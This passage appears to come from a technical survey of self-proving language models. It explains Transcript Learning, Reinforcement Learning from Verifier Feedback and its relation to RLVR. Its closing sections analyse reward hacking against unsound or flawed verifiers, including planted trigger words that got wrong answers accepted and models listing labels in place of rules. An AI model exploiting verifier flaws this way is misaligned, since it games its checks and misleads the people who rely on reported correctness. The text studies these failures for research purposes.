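The guarantee also depends on the hash function. The usual security proofs treat it as a completely random function, which no real hash function is. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found that the guarantee can fail for a widely studied proof system in practical use, whichever hash function it uses. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, thinks the circumstances are still highly contrived, but accepts that the result rules out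 a general security proof for the Fiat-Shamir method. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extended the finding to another class of proof systems and gave a countermeasure proven to work for that class. Designers therefore have to justify the method for each proof system they use it with.

### Someone has to state the ground truth

All these proof systems start from an exact statement of F*. In arithmetic, the definition of the GCD determines the answer for every pair of numbers. A scheduling problem has an exact statement once somebody lists the rules a schedule must satisfy. Program equivalence has one too, since two programs are equivalent if they give the same output on every input.

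A question must be stated exactly before a verifier can check its answers, but an exact statement isn't always enough. No program can decide whether every pair of programs is equivalent, and by the limit on IP, no interactive proof can settle every case. A verifier can still check written-out proofs of equivalence, as proof assistants do, and reject every wrong one. But some pairs of equivalent programs will have no proof that it accepts, so completeness fails. If the inputs have a fixed length, the problem becomes easier in principle, because a program can try them one at a time in limited memory.

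Many of the questions people ask language models have no F*. A person who asks whether to take a new job wants advice that depends on what they value, and they may not have worked that out. A forecast of tomorrow's weather will turn out right or wrong, but today's data do not determine which. A verifier could confirm today that a model applied a stated forecasting method correctly, but not that the forecast is right. Whether a text is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next, and careful reviewers disagree. A developer can ask a human judge to decide such cases, but then the proof of soundness no longer applies.

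Machine learning is popular partly because it does not need an exact definition of a correct answer. As Paradise notes, the people training a model may know F* only through samples. A collection of bird photographs labelled by experts is enough to train a classifier and estimate how often it is right, but not to write a verifier, which has to handle photographs that no expert has labelled. Nobody has a formula that determines from the pixels whether a picture shows a sparrow, so there is no precise claim for the model to prove.

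Many practical questions have a part that can be stated exactly. For a travel plan, a verifier can check that every train exists, that the connections leave enough time and that the total cost is within budget, but not that the traveller will enjoy the trip. Partial checking is useful as long as the user knows which part it covers.

Even where exact rules are possible, people can leave some out. If a hospital forgets to write down that nobody may work two night shifts in a row, a model can produce a rota that breaks this rule and still prove the rota correct. This can happen even if the verifier's soundness error is zero, because soundness concerns only the rules the hospital wrote down.

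## Learning from accepted transcripts

Models usually learn by following a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change a score. The training program then adjusts all the weights in the direction that raises the score fastest. The obvious score for a self-proving model is its verifiability, but the program can't differentiate the verifier's decision. The verifier is arbitrary code, and a small change to a weight usually leaves the verifier's output at "reject". Amit and colleagues also point out that the verifier outputs a single bit at the end of the interaction, so it can't guide the model during the earlier rounds.

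Transcript Learning (TL) trains the model to imitate successful proofs, without having to differentiate the verifier or wait for the model to find a valid proof by chance. Training requires inputs from μ and, for each one, a transcript that the verifier accepted.

### The algorithm

A language model writes one token at a time. A forward pass takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. A backward pass computes the gradient of the logarithm of one of those probabilities, which shows how to change the model's weights to make that token more likely. TL combines the two passes as follows, where θ is the model's weights.

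1. Draw an input x from μ and an accepted transcript for x.
2. Go through the tokens of the answer and of the prover's replies. For each one, give the model everything that comes before it, including the verifier's queries, and compute αi, the probability that the model assigns to the token in the transcript. (These probabilities have nothing to do with the α in "α-correct".)
3. Compute di, the gradient of log αi.
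4. Update the weights:

θ ← θ + η · (α1·α2·…·αn) · (d1 + d2 + … + dn),

where n is the number of these tokens and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that scales the step.

5. Do this N times in all, with a new input and transcript each time, and output the average of the weights over the whole run.

The verifier's queries are part of the prompt, but they have no α of their own. In *Lecture 13*, their notes on a lecture by Paradise, Zhao and Kang (2026) explain that the model generates only the answer and replies when it is in use, so it needs to learn only these tokens. Training on the queries also would not help when they are random. In the sumcheck example, each query is a random number between 0 and 100, so training could not raise its probability above 1/101 on average.

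For example, the honest transcript proving that the greatest common divisor (GCD) of 92 and 78 is 2 consists of the answer 2 and the coefficients −11 and 13. If each number is a single token, and the model gives probability 0.9 to the 2, 0.8 to the −11 that follows it, and 0.5 to the 13 after that, then the model writes exactly this transcript with probability 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.36.

The step is therefore η · 0.36 · (d1 + d2 + d3). The gradient of log α is the gradient of α divided by α, so the step amounts to η times

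0.40·∇α1 + 0.45·∇α2 + 0.72·∇α3,

where ∇ stands for "gradient of". The least certain token has the largest coefficient because improving it helps the product most. Raising α3 from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the product by 0.072, while raising α1 from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only 0.04.

### Why imitation raises verifiability

TL follows the gradient of what Amit and colleagues call the agreement, A(θ), which is related to verifiability but not the same. The agreement is the probability that the model exactly reproduces an honest transcript when x is drawn from μ, the honest transcript comes from the training source, and the model receives the same queries as the honest prover did. Without shared queries, two transcripts could differ merely because the verifier made different random choices.

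The first result about TL is that its step is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of A(θ). A single step depends on one random transcript, so it may point in a poor direction, but the average over all transcripts points in the direction of the gradient. The proof has four steps.

1. For a given x and honest transcript π*, the model writes the tokens one after another, so its probability of reproducing π* is the product p = α1·α2·…·αn.
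2. For any positive quantity p that depends smoothly on the weights, ∇p = p · ∇log p.
3. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so ∇log p = d1 + d2 + … + dn. Together with the previous step, this gives ∇p = (α1·…·αn) · (d1 + … + dn), which is the direction of the TL update.
4. A(θ) is the average of p over inputs and honest transcripts. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the average update direction is ∇A(θ).

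The verifier accepts whenever the model reproduces an honest transcript, so agreement is a lower bound on verifiability (A(θ) ≤ ver(θ)). If training raises A(θ) to 0.9, the model is at least 0.9-self-proving.

The bound can be very loose. For 212 and 159, the coefficients (1, −1) and (4, −5) both prove that the GCD is 53. If every training transcript contained the first kind of proof and a model always wrote the second, its agreement would be 0 and its verifiability 1, so low agreement doesn't imply low verifiability. TL would then push the model away from its own valid proofs and towards the ones in the data, which does no harm if training succeeds.

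### The convergence theorem

Amit and colleagues use this result to prove that, under certain conditions, TL produces a self-proving model after a known number of steps. Choose a tolerated failure rate ε and suppose that:

- A(θ) is concave, meaning that on the straight line between any two settings of the weights, its graph never dips below the straight line joining its values at the two ends;
- some setting θ* with length (norm) less than B_Norm has A(θ*) ≥ 1 − ε/2;
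- the gradient of the log-probability of any token, after any text, has length at most B_Lip, which limits how sharply the model's predictions can react to a change in the weights;
- the prover sends at most C tokens in total, counting the answer and all replies.

If TL starts from θ = 0 and runs for

N ≥ 4·C²·B_Norm²·B_Lip² / ε²

steps with learning rate η = B_Norm/(C·B_Lip·√N), the verifiability of its output is at least 1 − ε in expectation, which means on average over the random choice of training samples.

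As an example with invented values, let C = 10, B_Norm = 5, B_Lip = 1 and ε = 0.1. The bound is 4 · 100 · 25 · 1 / 0.01, so one million transcripts are enough for an expected verifiability of 0.9. The learning rate is 5/(10 · 1 · 1,000) = 0.0005. Reducing ε to 0.05 raises the bound to four million.

The proof treats TL as stochastic gradient ascent, the standard method of maximizing a function using noisy estimates of its gradient. By a textbook theorem, if the function is concave, its value at the output is on average at most B_Norm·G/√N below its value at θ*, where G is a limit on the length of the noisy gradient. In TL, the product of the α's is at most 1, and the sum has at most C terms, each of length at most B_Lip, so G = C·B_Lip. The stated N makes the average gap at most ε/2. The value at θ* may itself be up to ε/2 below 1, so the value at the output is on average at most ε below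 1.

Training on shorter proofs takes fewer samples because C limits the length of each noisy step. With more tokens, a single transcript can push the weights further in a misleading direction, so the algorithm must take smaller steps and average over more of them. Halving the number of tokens cuts the sample bound to a quarter. Designers of proof systems have long tried to reduce communication for other reasons, and Amit and colleagues present the theorem as a new one.

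The first version of the theorem, in the 2024 preprint by Amit and colleagues, has R²·(L + 1)² in place of C² in its bound, where R is the number of rounds and L is the maximum length of a reply. It therefore counts every reply as if it had the maximum length. For example, if a protocol has an answer of 10 tokens followed by ten rounds, in which one reply can take 1,000 tokens and the other nine take 10 each, the old bound squares 10 · 1,001 = 10,010, while the new one squares 1,100. The old bound on the number of samples is therefore about 80 times as large.

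### How realistic the assumptions are

Amit and colleagues acknowledge that concavity fails for neural networks. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the network's behaviour, so the original and swapped networks have the same agreement. If agreement were concave, the network halfway between them would have at least as high an agreement. But the two units are identical in that network, so it usually can't do whatever depended on their being different.

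The assumption is even stronger if taken literally, because an A(θ) that is concave over all weights must be constant, which would leave nothing to learn. The paper does not discuss this consequence. A concave function never rises above its tangents, so if A(θ) sloped anywhere, it would eventually follow the tangent there below zero. This is impossible because A(θ) is a probability.

Requiring concavity only for weights of length up to B_Norm does not help much. The all-zero weights lie halfway between θ* and −θ*, so A(0) would have to be at least half of A(θ*). With ε = 0.1, an untrained model with all-zero weights would have to reproduce at least 47.5% of the honest transcripts. But a transformer with all-zero weights gives every token the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 210 tokens it reproduces a nine-token transcript with probability of about 10⁻²¹. No language model in practical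 use comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions.

Amit and colleagues defend the assumption as a common simplification that helps build intuition, and they cite work that proves convergence without it for other learning problems. The theorem shows how the number of samples depends on proof length and accuracy in an idealised case. It doesn't explain why training a transformer this way works, and the sample sizes it gives are not predictions for real training runs.

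The condition on θ* has a different problem. Amit and colleagues support it with theoretical results that transformers can carry out any computation in principle, but those results don't establish how large the weights need to be. This matters because B_Norm is squared in the bound. Some such condition is unavoidable, though, since no training method can find good weights if none exist.

The main text of the paper also states the condition in a weaker form than the proof needs. The informal theorem requires the model with weights θ* to be (1 − ε/2)-self-proving. The formal theorem in the appendix requires A(θ*) ≥ 1 − ε/2, as does Paradise's lecture. When answers have several valid proofs, a model can meet the first condition but not the second. Suppose the training source picks evenly among k valid proofs for every input. Whichever valid proof the model writes, the source picks the same one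 with probability 1/k, so A(θ) can never exceed 1/k. With just two proofs per input, A(θ) is at most 1/2, so no θ* satisfies the formal condition for any ε below 1, even if a perfect self-proving model exists.

This happens easily in the GCD proof system, where every correct answer has infinitely many valid pairs of coefficients. The remedy is to use a source that always gives the same proof for the same input, such as the extended Euclidean algorithm. A dataset that mixes proofs from different solvers or people generally doesn't meet this requirement.

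### The weight on each transcript

The product of the α's is also a problem because it can be tiny for long transcripts. In the three-token example it was 0.36. For a transcript of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, even though the model predicts every token well. If both transcripts appear in the same batch, the short one gets more than 10,000 times the weight of the long one. The model therefore learns mostly from transcripts it can already nearly reproduce. An untrained model learns almost nothing, because with a weight of 10⁻²¹ the first steps would be too small to matter at any ordinary learning rate.

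Ordinary language-model training does not have this factor. It minimises the cross-entropy, the average over transcripts of −(log α1 + … + log αn), so its step is η · (d1 + … + dn). Tokens that the model gives a low probability therefore have a strong influence from the start.

Cross-entropy training also pushes up a lower bound on verifiability, by a short argument that the paper does not include. Call the cross-entropy L, using natural logarithms and adding up over all the prover's tokens in a transcript. A(θ) is the ordinary average of the products α1·…·αn over all transcripts, and e^(−L) is their geometric mean. An ordinary average is never smaller than a geometric mean, so

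ver(θ) ≥ A(θ) ≥ e^(−L).

A model with L = 0.05, for example, is at least 0.95-self-proving. L is also convex for very simple models, in which the scores used to compute the probabilities depend linearly on the weights. For these models, −L is therefore concave, a property that is implausible for A(θ).

The experiments may not have used the algorithm's weighted update. The paper's appendix names nanoGPT, a compact public implementation of the GPT architecture, and the AdamW optimiser, and says that the loss ignores the input and the padding. It doesn't mention multiplying by the product of the α's, and nanoGPT's standard loss is cross-entropy. The reported results are therefore good evidence that a model can learn to prove its answers by imitating accepted transcripts, but not necessarily that the weighted update works in practice.

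### Where the transcripts come from

Amit and colleagues call the source of training data a transcript generator. Given an input, it produces a transcript whose queries have the same distribution as the verifier's own. The generator is honest if the verifier accepts every transcript it can produce. It doesn't have to be the honest prover from the definition of completeness. Training can also use transcripts collected long before it begins.

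The condition on the queries keeps a model from learning from transcripts that were accepted only by luck. In the sumcheck example, the true sum was 11, but a prover that claimed 12 could get through if the verifier picked the number 0. Suppose someone runs this cheating prover thousands of times and keeps only the accepted transcripts. All of them have the wrong answer, and a model that imitates them will fail against a live verifier about 98% of the time. Amit and colleagues' definition excludes this collection because the lucky queries are far too common in it. If a generator meets both conditions, all its answers are correct, since a prover with a wrong answer can't convince the verifier every time. For a proof system with s = 0, such as the one for the GCD, it is safe to keep every transcript the verifier accepts.

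The most direct way to get transcripts is to run an honest prover. This is practical when the prover runs in polynomial time, as in doubly efficient proof systems. For the GCD, it means running the extended Euclidean algorithm. The inputs should come from the same distribution μ that the model's inputs will come from in use.

Zhao and Kang argue that training a model can be worthwhile even when an efficient honest prover already exists, because the model may take less computation to run. An honest prover has to handle every possible input, including the hardest, while the model only has to handle inputs from μ, which are often easier. Generating the transcripts and training on them happen only once, after which the honest prover is no longer needed. A model could therefore save computation by replacing a solver that takes hours per problem, but not for the GCD, where the Euclidean algorithm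 is far faster than any transformer. Zhao and Kang add that people rarely use an honest prover this way in practice because it takes too much computation. They usually do a little transcript learning and then switch to Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, which trains the model on its own accepted attempts.

The other way is to choose the solution first and build the problem from it. Amit and colleagues take this idea from earlier work on training models for advanced mathematics. It is useful when a problem is hard to solve but easy to construct around a known solution. For example, finding the prime factors of a 600-digit number may be infeasible, but a computer can multiply primes to make such a number in a fraction of a second.

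The paper's example comes from cryptography. The Diffie–Hellman key exchange lets two parties agree on a secret over a public channel. Setting it up requires a large prime p and the prime factors of p − 1. Someone who starts from p has to factor p − 1, which is generally hard. They can instead work backwards by choosing some primes, multiplying them, adding 1 and testing whether the result is prime. Efficient tests for this exist. The factors 2, 5 and 11 give 111, which fails because it is 3 · 37. The factors 2, 3 and 11 give 67, which is prime, so the training example is the input 67 with the proof "66 = 2 · 3 · 11".

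Amit and colleagues expect to find a prime after a few attempts. Finding one takes more attempts at the sizes used in cryptography, because only about one in 700 odd numbers of 2,048 bits is prime. Running several hundred quick primality tests is still easy compared with factoring.

The main risk of working backwards is biased data. If the generator uses only primes below 20 as factors, every p in the training set is one more than a product of small primes. A model can do well on this set by dividing p − 1 by 2, 3, 5 and so on, but it will fail on 107, because 106 = 2 · 53, and on most large primes that someone else has chosen. Amit and colleagues warn that a model may learn the patterns of the construction instead of a general skill. They recommend using diverse generators and testing on inputs outside the training distribution. For this example, they cite a method of drawing random numbers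 in factored form, which avoids picking the factors by an arbitrary rule.

The bias doesn't affect soundness, but a developer who measures verifiability only on generated problems will overestimate how often the model can prove its answers in actual use.

### Showing the model intermediate steps

Designers of proof systems keep messages short, so a proof contains only what the verifier needs to check the answer. This makes it a poor lesson in how to find one. Given 46 and 39, a model trained on plain transcripts has to produce the answer 1 and the coefficients −11 and 13 with no room for working. The extended Euclidean algorithm reaches the same coefficients through a series of small steps:

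| Remainder | Coefficient of 46 | Quotient |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1 | 1 |
| 39 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | −11 | |

Each remainder equals the coefficient beside it times 46, plus some multiple of 39. For example, 4 = −5·46 + 6·39. The quotient in each row is the number of times the next remainder fits into this one. To get a new row, the algorithm takes the row two above and subtracts that row's quotient times the row directly above. The last coefficient is −5 − 1·6 = −11. The algorithm then computes the coefficient of 39 as (1 + 11·46)/39 = 13.

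Amit and colleagues let the model write such steps, which they call annotations, before each reply. An annotation system consists of two programs:

- The annotator works during training. It takes an input and an accepted transcript and adds the intermediate steps. It needs about as much computing power as the honest prover, because it has to redo the prover's computation and record it.
- The extractor works when the model is in use. It removes the annotation from each reply and passes only the remainder to the verifier. It can be extremely simple, for instance a program that cuts off a fixed number of tokens.

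The model receives its own earlier annotations as input in later rounds, but the verifier never receives any, so the verifier's code and proof of soundness don't change. The verifier checks the final reply in the same way whether or not the annotation contains mistakes.

In the GCD experiment, the annotator keeps only the first T steps to limit the length of the sequences. With T = 3, the model writes the first three rows of the table for 46 and 39, then has to produce −11 and 13 without writing the remaining rows. The model gives its answer, that the GCD is 1, before the annotation, so the annotation can help it prove the answer but not find it.

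Annotations resemble chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. Amit and colleagues make this comparison, and add that even a plain transcript is a kind of chain of thought, in which the verifier's queries determine the steps. The main difference is that annotations are only working notes for the model, while a person may take a chain of thought as a reason to believe the answer.

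The convergence theorem gives no reason to expect annotations to help. The model has to learn the annotations too, so their tokens count towards C. If each number takes three tokens (a sign, a digit and a separator), the answer and coefficients for 46 and 39 take nine tokens, and three annotated steps add 27. This makes C four times as large and the bound on the number of samples sixteen times as large. Agreement also becomes harder to achieve, because the model has to reproduce the working as well as the proof.

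In the GCD experiment, annotated training nevertheless worked much better than plain TL. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient number of samples, not the minimum. The other constants in the bound can change too. Each row of the table follows from the two before it by simple arithmetic, and a network may need much smaller weights to learn such steps than to produce −11 and 13 directly.

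## Learning from the verifier's decisions

Transcript Learning (TL) needs a supply of accepted transcripts, and it pushes a model away from valid proofs that differ from those in the data. Amit and colleagues propose a second training method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), that has neither problem. The model tries to answer questions and prove its answers, and training makes the attempts that the verifier accepted more likely. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, which in RLVF is 1 when the verifier accepts and 0 when it rejects.

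### The algorithm

The learner, the program that carries out the training, has the verifier's code. It can simulate the verifier as often as necessary because the verifier is efficient. It starts from given weights θ0 and repeats these steps:

1. Draw an input x from μ and let the model generate an answer y.
2. In each round, run the verifier's code with fresh coin flips to get the next query, and let the model reply.
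3. Run the verifier's final check.
4. If the verifier rejects, leave the weights as they are. If it accepts, compute di, the gradient of the log-probability, for each token in the model's answer and replies, and update

θ ← θ + η · (d1 + d2 + … + dn).

As in TL, the output is the average of the weights over the whole run.

The learner doesn't need to know the correct answer to x, and it doesn't need an honest prover. Rejected attempts also take relatively little computation. The learner has to generate them, but it can skip the backward pass, which is more computationally intensive than the forward pass.

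The TL update multiplies the sum of the gradients by α1·α2·…·αn, the probability that the model writes the given transcript. RLVF omits this factor because the model writes the transcripts itself, so likely transcripts already appear more often. Suppose a model is given the inputs 212 and 159. It answers 53 with the coefficients (1, −1) in 30% of its attempts and with (4, −5) in 10%, and the verifier rejects the other 60%. If the TL data contain only the first proof, TL reinforces that proof with a weight of 0.3 and ignores the second. In 1,000 attempts under RLVF, the learner reinforces the first proof about 300 times and the second about 100 times, each time with a weight of 1.

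### Why the step follows verifiability

RLVF follows the gradient of verifiability itself, whereas TL follows the gradient of the agreement, which is only a lower bound on verifiability. The proof for RLVF uses the same calculus as the proof for TL.

For a fixed input x, the verifier and the model take turns writing the transcript π, so the probability of a complete transcript is the product Q(π)·p(π). Q(π) is the probability that the verifier chooses the queries in π, given what came before each one, and p(π) is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to its own tokens.

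1. The probability that the verifier accepts on input x is the sum of Q(π)·p(π) over all accepted transcripts π.
2. Only p(π) depends on the weights. As in TL, its gradient is p(π)·(d1 + … + dn).
3. The gradient of the sum is therefore the sum of Q(π)·p(π)·(d1 + … + dn) over all accepted transcripts.
4. Q(π)·p(π) is also how often π occurs when the model and the verifier interact. The sum is therefore the average of Acc·(d1 + … + dn) over their interactions, where Acc is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects.
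5. Averaging over inputs from μ gives

∇ver(θ) = E[Acc · (d1 + … + dn)].

The expression in brackets is the direction of the RLVF step, so the step is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of verifiability. (If the verifier flips more coins for its final check, they count as part of the transcript.) The learner doesn't differentiate the verifier's decision, which only determines which transcripts appear in the sum. Amit and colleagues state this result correctly, but the proof in their appendix has an extra gradient sign in front of each d, which would make the terms second derivatives if taken literally.

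In the example with 212 and 159, the average step is 0.3·∇log p1 + 0.1·∇log p2, where p1 = 0.3 and p2 = 0.1 are the probabilities of the two proofs. This equals ∇p1 + ∇p2, the gradient of the acceptance probability p1 + p2, which is currently 0.4.

Amit and colleagues identify RLVF as the policy gradient method, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, with the verifier's decision as the reward. Implementations of this method usually subtract a baseline b from the reward, which makes the steps less noisy without changing the average step. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all transcripts add up to 1, so the average of d1 + … + dn over all of them is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. With b = 0.4, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 0.6 and a rejected one gets −0.4, so the model also learns from rejected attempts. The baseline helps most when the model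 is already good. If the verifier accepts everything the model writes, plain RLVF keeps moving the weights at random, while setting b = 1 makes every step zero.

The lemma describes only the average direction of a single step, so it doesn't guarantee that many steps lead to a model with high verifiability. Amit and colleagues don't prove that RLVF converges. They leave that analysis to future work because the convergence of policy gradient methods is itself a difficult research area. In his March 2026 lecture, Paradise still listed bounds on the number of samples among the projects under way.

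Training can stall because, under the formula, an input on which the model never succeeds adds nothing to the gradient. If a model can prove its answers on 60% of inputs and has practically no chance on the rest, all the feedback comes from the 60%. The model can improve on the other inputs only if what it learns from the first group carries over.

### The cold start

This problem is worst at the beginning of training, when the model may be unable to prove anything. In their experiment, Amit and colleagues use batches of 2,048 inputs, with one attempt at each. If the model's verifiability is 1 in 1,000, a batch contains about two accepted transcripts on average, but about one batch in eight contains none and leaves the weights unchanged. If its verifiability is 1 in a million, only about one batch in 490 contains an accepted transcript. The transformer with all-zero weights, whose chance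 of writing a given proof was about 1 in 10²¹, would never start learning.

Long protocols make the problem worse. If a model gets each of 20 replies right with probability 0.7, it completes the protocol with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250. A rejection also doesn't show which reply was wrong, whereas TL gives the model a correct example of every reply. Amit and colleagues compare this to the distinction, from earlier work on mathematical reasoning, between supervising a model's process and supervising only its outcome.

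They therefore recommend using TL first and RLVF second. TL only has to produce a model that succeeds often enough for RLVF to have accepted transcripts to reinforce. Even at a verifiability of 0.1, a batch of 2,048 contains about 200 of them. This reduces the need for an honest prover but doesn't remove it, since someone still has to supply the transcripts for TL. A model that has already learned related skills from other data may not need TL.

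### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is closely related to RLVF and has become much better known. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced it in November 2024, six months after the first preprint on self-proving models. Tülu 3 is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, and RLVR is the last stage of their training. The model writes a response to a prompt, and a program checks it. The reward is 10 if the response passes and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from what it was at the start of this stage.

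Lambert and colleagues used about 30,000 prompts. Half came from GSM8K and MATH, two collections of mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as a minimum length. The accuracy of the version with 8 billion weights rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the GSM8K test questions and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The version with 70 billion weights stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. There was no cold start, because earlier training had already produced models that solved many of the problems.

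*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, says that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models and credits DeepSeek-R1 with making it popular. DeepSeek-R1 used a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to each prompt, and their average reward serves as the baseline. If all the responses fail, each reward equals the average and the prompt contributes nothing to training. Very hard prompts therefore have their own cold-start problem. With 16 responses and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, at least one response passes only about 1.6% of the time.

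Amit and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that RLVR "implements RLVF", with the penalty as an addition. Paradise presents the history the same way in his lecture, although his outline calls it "RLVF adoption (sort of)". Lambert and colleagues give a different account of RLVR's origin. They call it a novel method based on a simple principle common in reinforcement learning, and a simplified form of earlier methods such as STaR and TRICE, which used known answers to improve a model's written reasoning. They also name VinePPO, another 2024 project, which had already trained models on GSM8K and MATH problems with a reward of 1 or 0 depending on whether the answer was correct. They don't cite Amit and colleagues.

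The claim is therefore fair mathematically. Without the penalty, RLVR and RLVF both maximise the probability that a checking program accepts, and both estimate the gradient from the model's own attempts. But *Tülu 3* contains no evidence for the claim as history. Rewarding a program for passing a test is an old idea, and the two groups could easily have applied it to language models independently.

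### What remains after training

The two methods usually differ in the information the checking program needs. For a GSM8K problem, the RLVR checker compares the last number in the response with a stored answer, or label. This works during training because the data come with labels. When a user later asks a new question, there is no label, so the checker can't be used. Training has made the model right more often, but the user still can't tell whether a particular answer is correct.

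When a model is trained to compute greatest common divisors (GCDs), RLVR with stored labels rewards it for answering 53 for the inputs 212 and 159. RLVF rewards it only if it also gives a valid pair of coefficients. The two models may answer equally well, but only the one trained with RLVF can show someone else that its GCD of two new numbers is correct. In the definition's terms, RLVR with labels raises correctness and RLVF raises verifiability.

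Comparing an answer with a correct label is sound in a limited sense, since a wrong final answer can't pass if the program compares the two properly. But this works only for questions that somebody has already answered. The verifier in a proof system has to work without the correct label, so it is harder to design.

Some RLVR checkers work without labels. A program that counts words needs only the prompt and the response, so a user can run it on any new request with a word limit. The half of the Tülu 3 data checked by such programs comes close to the self-proving setting, and the response needs no separate proof. However, the program checks only the constraint, so a response of the right length can still be false or useless.

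The constraints in Tülu 3 also show how much an acceptance rate can depend on the input distribution. The version with 8 billion weights satisfied 82.4% of the prompts in IFEval, an existing test of checkable instructions. Lambert and colleagues then built a second test with the same structure but different constraints, and the model satisfied only 24.3%, although the checker works equally well on both tests. The other models they tested also did much worse on the second test. Lambert and colleagues suspect that models overfit to the constraints in IFEval, but the new constraints may also be harder.

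### Training against an unsound verifier

Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. If the verifier is sound, wrong answers can contribute at most s to verifiability, whatever weights the model learns. The model may still learn to cheat on a question that it can't solve. In the earlier sumcheck example, a prover that plays well passes with a false claim about 2% of the time. RLVF would reinforce those lucky passes, but no amount of training could raise the rate above that.

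Without soundness there may be no such limit. If the GCD verifier didn't check the Bézout equation, it would accept any common divisor. A model that gives the right GCD 90% of the time, and otherwise gives numbers that don't divide both inputs, would get an average reward of 0.9. A model that always answers 1 would get a reward of 1, because 1 divides every integer. But it would be correct only about 61% of the time if the inputs are large integers drawn uniformly at random, because that is how often their GCD is 1. Moving from the first model to the second therefore raises the reward but lowers correctness, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen without the model understanding the verifier or intending to deceive it, as long as the model answers 1 often enough by chance for training to reinforce that answer.

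Not every mistake by a verifier has this effect. Suppose it accepts each wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects each correct one with probability ρ⁻, whatever the answer looks like. Then the average reward is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · Pr[correct].

The first term is constant, so the gradient of the reward is the gradient of correctness multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, the average step points in the right direction and is 70% as long as it would be if both rates were 0. The average step is zero if J = 0, and training makes the model worse if J is negative.

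Experiments partly agree with this. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Lv and colleagues, who trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers to those questions were rewarded and right ones weren't. Although J was then only 0.2, accuracy on a standard set of problems rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. When half of the rewards were flipped, making J 0, the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, which the formula doesn't predict.

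*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to correct for known error rates. The first replaces the reward with one that is right on average. For the rates above, an acceptance counts as 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejection as −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. A correct answer then earns 0.8·1.29 − 0.2·0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0. If the rates are the same for all inputs, this correction only makes the average step longer. The length still matters in RLVR, where the training objective balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The second correction reweights the terms of the update and needs only ρ⁻. Cai and colleagues found that both corrections improved training with artificial and with real verifier errors, and that the second was more stable when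 errors were frequent.

These corrections assume that the verifier's mistakes don't depend on the model's wording. If they do, the model can learn to trigger them, so an error that is rare at first can become common. Egashira and colleagues planted such mistakes in a checker for arithmetic tasks. When the word "python" could get a wrong answer accepted, the trained model solved only 0.6% of tasks on its first attempt, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When the trigger was opening the response with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a drop. The size of the drop depended on how much a trigger improved the reward and how often the model used it before training.

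Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, but ordinary checkers have similar gaps. In another study in the survey, by Helff and colleagues, models had to find a rule that explained a set of labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the model's output produced the right labels. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one instead of stating a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker was a deterministic program that worked as written, so the fault was in its specification, which allowed a list of the examples in place of a rule.

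The damage is sometimes small. Zhang and colleagues trained models on programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs through. According to Gupta and Joshi, this inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected accuracy on separate problems. They conclude from the 58 studies that the frequency of errors matters less than the kind of error, in particular whether the model can learn to exploit it. An automatic checker can prevent reward hacking at most in what it actually checks, and passing a weak set of tests doesn't show that a program is correct. This limits the claim of an earlier survey they cite, which presented RLVR as practically free of reward hacking, arguing that a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

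In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out the conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls. They also show that the data observed during RLVR are in general not enough to detect which accepted answers are wrong. These data include only questions, responses and the verifier's decisions, so a steady rise in acceptances could mean either that the model is solving more problems or that it has found a flaw in the verifier. They propose auditing some of the responses for correctness and using the results to adjust the training. In their experiments, which included a language model, these partial audits reduced the number of accepted errors and raised correctness.

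A proof of soundness also provides information that the training data lack, and it covers all responses, including those the model has not yet produced. Testing the verifier on a sample of wrong answers is a poor substitute, because the sample comes from the model as it was when tested. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

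Paradise remarked that few of the verifiers in RLVR come with a proof of soundness. He lists RLVF with a weaker, average-case form of soundness as a topic for future work, which he says would lead to a useful and meaningful notion in the optimistic case and to "verifier hacking" in the pessimistic one.

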